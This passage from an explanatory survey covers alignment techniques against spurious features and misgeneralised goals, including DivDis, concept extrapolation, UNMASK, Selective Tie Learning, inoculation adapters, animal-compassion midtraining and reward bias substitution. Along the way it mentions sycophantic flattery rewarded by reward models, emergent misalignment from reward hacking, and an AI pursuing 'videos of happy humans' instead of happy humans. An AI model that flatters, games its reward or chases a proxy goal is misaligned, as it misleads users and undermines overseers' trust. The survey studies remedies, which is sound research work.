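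The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a method whose settings the researchers had tuned with group labels. When tuned without those labels, the other method scored only 40.6%, so DivDis is most useful when nobody knows what the groups are.

The method can separate two features only if they sometimes occur separately in the unlabelled data. If every unlabelled cow also stood on grass, the animal and background rules would give identical answers, and pressure to disagree couldn't separate them. The method also relies on people labelling the deciding cases correctly. If a reward model's two heads disagreed about warm praise for a doomed business plan, someone who knew that the plan would fail could pick the right head. But if a thief in the SmartVault swapped the diamond for a convincing fake,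 a person who trusted the camera would pick the wrong head.

### Happy humans and videos of happy humans

Stuart Armstrong, whose company's algorithm constructed the two candidate goals in CoinRun, has a more general version of this idea. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, argues that nearly all human concepts refer to collections of correlated features. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart the patient's circulation. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest those surgeons for murder. The primer calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering" and proposes concept extrapolation as the remedy.

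Safety measures can splinter too. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong discusses a formula that other researchers proposed for limiting an AI's power. It penalises the AI for changing its ability to achieve various goals. The formula matches what people mean by power in typical situations but diverges from that meaning in more general ones.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong imagines training an AI on videos of happy people and videos of sad people, with a higher reward for the happy ones. The goals "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" both fit this training, and a powerful AI that adopted the second might fill the universe with videos. Armstrong wants the AI to generate both goals. It could then ask people which one they meant, or act on a conservative mixture of the two.

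One such mixture adds the logarithms of the rewards. Suppose that a unit of money can make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos. An AI that maximised the number of happy people plus the number of videos would spend everything on videos. If it instead maximises

log(happy people) + log(videos)

and spends a share x of its budget on people, the part that depends on x is log x + log(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half. Half the money goes to people, however cheap videos are. This is wasteful, but much better than spending nothing on people.

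One objection is that far more than two candidate rules may fit the labels. Armstrong gives the example of pictures with one handwritten digit above another, in which two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of rules fit. Armstrong replies that unlabelled pictures can show which candidates matter. If some of them show a zero above a one, then the top and bottom digits can differ, while the left and right halves of each digit still match. Like DivDis, this approach only works with data in which the relevant features vary separately.

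Some candidates are also direct opposites. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, suggests that someone who wants a high bank balance might want it to be high always, or only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. After that point, no mixture can satisfy both. This is Goodman's "grue" applied to values. Armstrong would ignore the reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it, and says that conservative mixing is a placeholder for a fuller method. His reply seems right about Bitcoin, but it depends on the AI knowing which changes people would consider relevant, and in less contrived cases the AI may not have learned that.

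The intended candidate could also be missing from the list. Armstrong strongly believes that an AI with a good model of the world would find it fairly easily, because real, happy humans explain the videos much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do, but he acknowledges that he hasn't proved this. If he's wrong, people could only choose the best of several wrong goals. Asking is also easier for an image classifier, which can show someone a photograph, than for an AI whose candidate goals involve concepts that people have no words for.

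### Searching text for shortcuts

Developers can also search a dataset directly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts in text by writing each candidate as a true-or-false rule that a computer can check, such as whether a review contains a certain word. The program looks for rules that predict the labels, then edits the pattern each one describes out of some texts to see whether the model's predictions change. The same rules can sort the examples into groups for retraining the model.

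The editing step matters because a pattern can predict the label even if the model doesn't use it. On sentiment data, *UNMASK* found no feature that the models used. In other tests, editing revealed differences between model architectures that the correlations alone could not show. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the automatically generated groups worked as well for last-layer retraining as hand-labelled groups. The search also ran without modification on preference data used to test reward models.

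The method is useful for finding crude cues that a simple rule can check, such as an answer opening with "Sure, here is the response:". It can't detect shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style, such as flattering the reader, and the distinctions that matter most for alignment are rarely simple enough for such a rule. Removing a phrase can also change other properties of a text, so the tests may overstate how much the model relies on that phrase.

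### Pairs with no winner

After developers identify an unwanted feature, they still have to teach the model to ignore it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) does this with ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. Each answer in a tie is equally likely to count as the winner, so training rewards the model for having no preference between them.

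The reward model that scored answers as a × helps + b × pleases shows why this works. Comparing answers that have both properties with answers that have neither established that a + b was 2, but not how to divide the credit. Now add a tie between two equally helpful answers, only one of which pleases. Their scores differ by b, so the average loss is

−½ [log σ(b) + log σ(−b)], where σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b))

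This is smallest when b is 0, which leaves a = 2. The model then assigns an 88% probability to choosing the accurate warning over the flattering praise, even though nobody compared the two. But ties would not completely cancel a misdirected signal. If raters had preferred praise to accurate warnings in other pairs, those pairs would still push b up.

Moya and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on people's choices without a separate reward model. In effect, the assistant's reward for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. For a tie whose two answers differ in reward by m, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 2 therefore has between seven and eight times the effect of a similar one with m = 0.2, and a tie with m = 0 has no effect.

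This suggests a way to choose ties that takes little extra work. The researchers first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then measured m for each available tie and kept those with the largest differences, ignoring the sign. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this is the best choice on average for anyone who knows only the values of m. It isn't always the best choice for a particular set of ties, since some ties can increase the model's reliance on an unwanted feature.

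The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's value, but seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were associated with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. They made ties by copying a hotel's profile and replacing all seven details. The model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ones. In another task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Selecting the ties raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

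A program can delete an emoji without changing what an answer says, but flattery is harder to remove without affecting the rest of the answer. Rewriting a warning in a colder tone could make it harder for a nervous reader to take in, so the two versions would no longer be equally helpful. Moya and colleagues assume that a supply of reliable ties, or pairs of equally helpful answers, exists, and leave open how to construct them for natural data.

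### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes every useful training example also shows something unwanted, such as flattery in an accurate answer. Inoculation prompting, a remedy for emergent misalignment, can help in these cases. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then remove the request after training.

A simplified calculation shows why the request helps. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and flattery is a single yes-or-no output. Training on a flattering example would push the model towards flattery with a strength of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the instruction "Flatter the user" raises the probability of flattery to 90%, the push falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the model has little left to learn about flattering. The instruction doesn't make the model more accurate, so the model still learns accuracy from the example.

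*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer's use of inoculation prompting in production training, which reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. The paper also lists several drawbacks. The method works poorly if the model can't or won't show the unwanted trait on request. It can also suppress wanted traits, and in reinforcement learning the request can lead the model to try more of the bad strategies. The trait may also remain tied to the wording of the request, so that even a negated version of the request can bring it back.

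Their alternative replaces the request with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again:

1. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They attach it to the model, keep its weights fixed, and train a second adapter on the data that mix wanted and unwanted traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

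Since the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, the second has less reason to learn it.

In one test, the training answers were French text in a cipher that shifted each letter according to its position. The model never saw an ordinary French word in this training. When the first adapter supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in French but didn't reliably learn to write in the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the original model couldn't use the cipher when told to. Ordinary training also taught the cipher poorly, so this test demonstrates the method more than it measures how well the method suppresses a strong skill.

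The basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits across nine experiments, but the models kept less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting. Two other versions learned how strongly to apply the adapter to each part of the text. They preserved more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted one less, and more prompts unexpectedly brought it back. In the three experiments designed to look for such prompts, Riché and colleagues found none that the basic version had introduced. An automated search also found none, though it could have missed some.

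Two control experiments support the explanation. An adapter with random weights had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait had less effect than one trained on the unwanted trait. But the uncertainty in the averages was large, so it isn't clear how much better adapters are than the alternatives. Developers still have to recognise the unwanted trait and collect examples that show it alone.

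### Documents about a value

A developer might instead hope to teach a general value that the model will apply in cases nobody has listed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried this with compassion for animals. They used a language model to write reports and policy papers in which attention to animal welfare was part of competent work. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict this text, as in pretraining. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions with compassionate answers.

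After training on 3,000 documents, the model scored 77% on a 26-question test about animal welfare, compared with 40% for the model trained on questions and answers. The test included situations absent from the training data, such as encounters with fictional species. The effect also extended to compassion for humans, which the documents didn't cover, and the model did no worse on standard safety tests.

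This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but the document-trained model learned from about 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the other model from only 0.19 million, so the amount of text could explain much of the gap. The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and graded the test answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers that discussed the subject the way it does.

The documents also didn't distinguish "be compassionate" from "be compassionate when it leads to better results", because they consistently described compassionate choices as leading to better results, such as greater efficiency. A document about a farm that accepts lower profits to spare its animals pain would help separate the two. Brazilek and Tidmarsh avoided telling the model that it should care about animals, because they wanted it to absorb the value rather than repeat a phrase. Their experiment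 therefore can't show whether documents that state and explain a principle would generalise better.

The advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite earlier work by Tice and colleagues in which the effects of documents about well-behaved AI systems survived post-training. Tice and colleagues also found that adding such documents only near the end of pretraining was somewhat less effective, so timing may partly explain the difference. A developer who adds them before post-training would need to check whether the value remains afterwards.

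### When one correction creates another bias

Ties and penalties target features that developers have already noticed. The length penalty described earlier shortened answers but also made them more confident, a shift that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. It can happen even when the correction does not change the reward for the other feature.

Suppose a reward model gives a points for each standard deviation of extra length and b points for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in the assistant's original answers. If both features follow a normal distribution, the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original behaviour is

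change in average length = (a + ρb)/β

change in average confidence = (b + ρa)/β

Longer answers often contain more caveats, so suppose ρ is −0.5. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and β = 1, the averages are as follows, in standard deviations from their starting values.

| Reward | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence both rewarded | +0.75 | 0 |
| Reward for length removed | −0.25 | +0.5 |

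Before the correction, the reward for length indirectly encouraged caveats, which happened to cancel the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for length lets the reward for confidence take effect. In general, setting a to zero changes average confidence by −ρa/β, so confidence rises only if longer answers tended to be less confident. If longer answers tended to be more confident, the correction would reduce both length and confidence. The correction can also change true quality, because removing the reward for length makes the assistant less accurate if longer answers tend to be more accurate.

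The results of the length penalty fit this pattern. As average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right, with the AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

Length may be correlated with sycophancy too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, but it had no clear effect on sycophancy in their training runs, so this risk is unconfirmed.

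Corrections can also fail on the feature they target. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all the answers in one benchmark, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But this overall figure hid biases in opposite directions. An assistant learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. On a set of mathematics problems, all five favoured longer ones.

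Correcting several features together can prevent some of this substitution. In the hotel experiment, the ties changed all seven irrelevant details at once, so none was left to replace the others. Nobody has a complete list of the irrelevant features of open-ended answers, so even the tests that Lamparth and colleagues recommend would rule out substitution only among the features that the developers measured.
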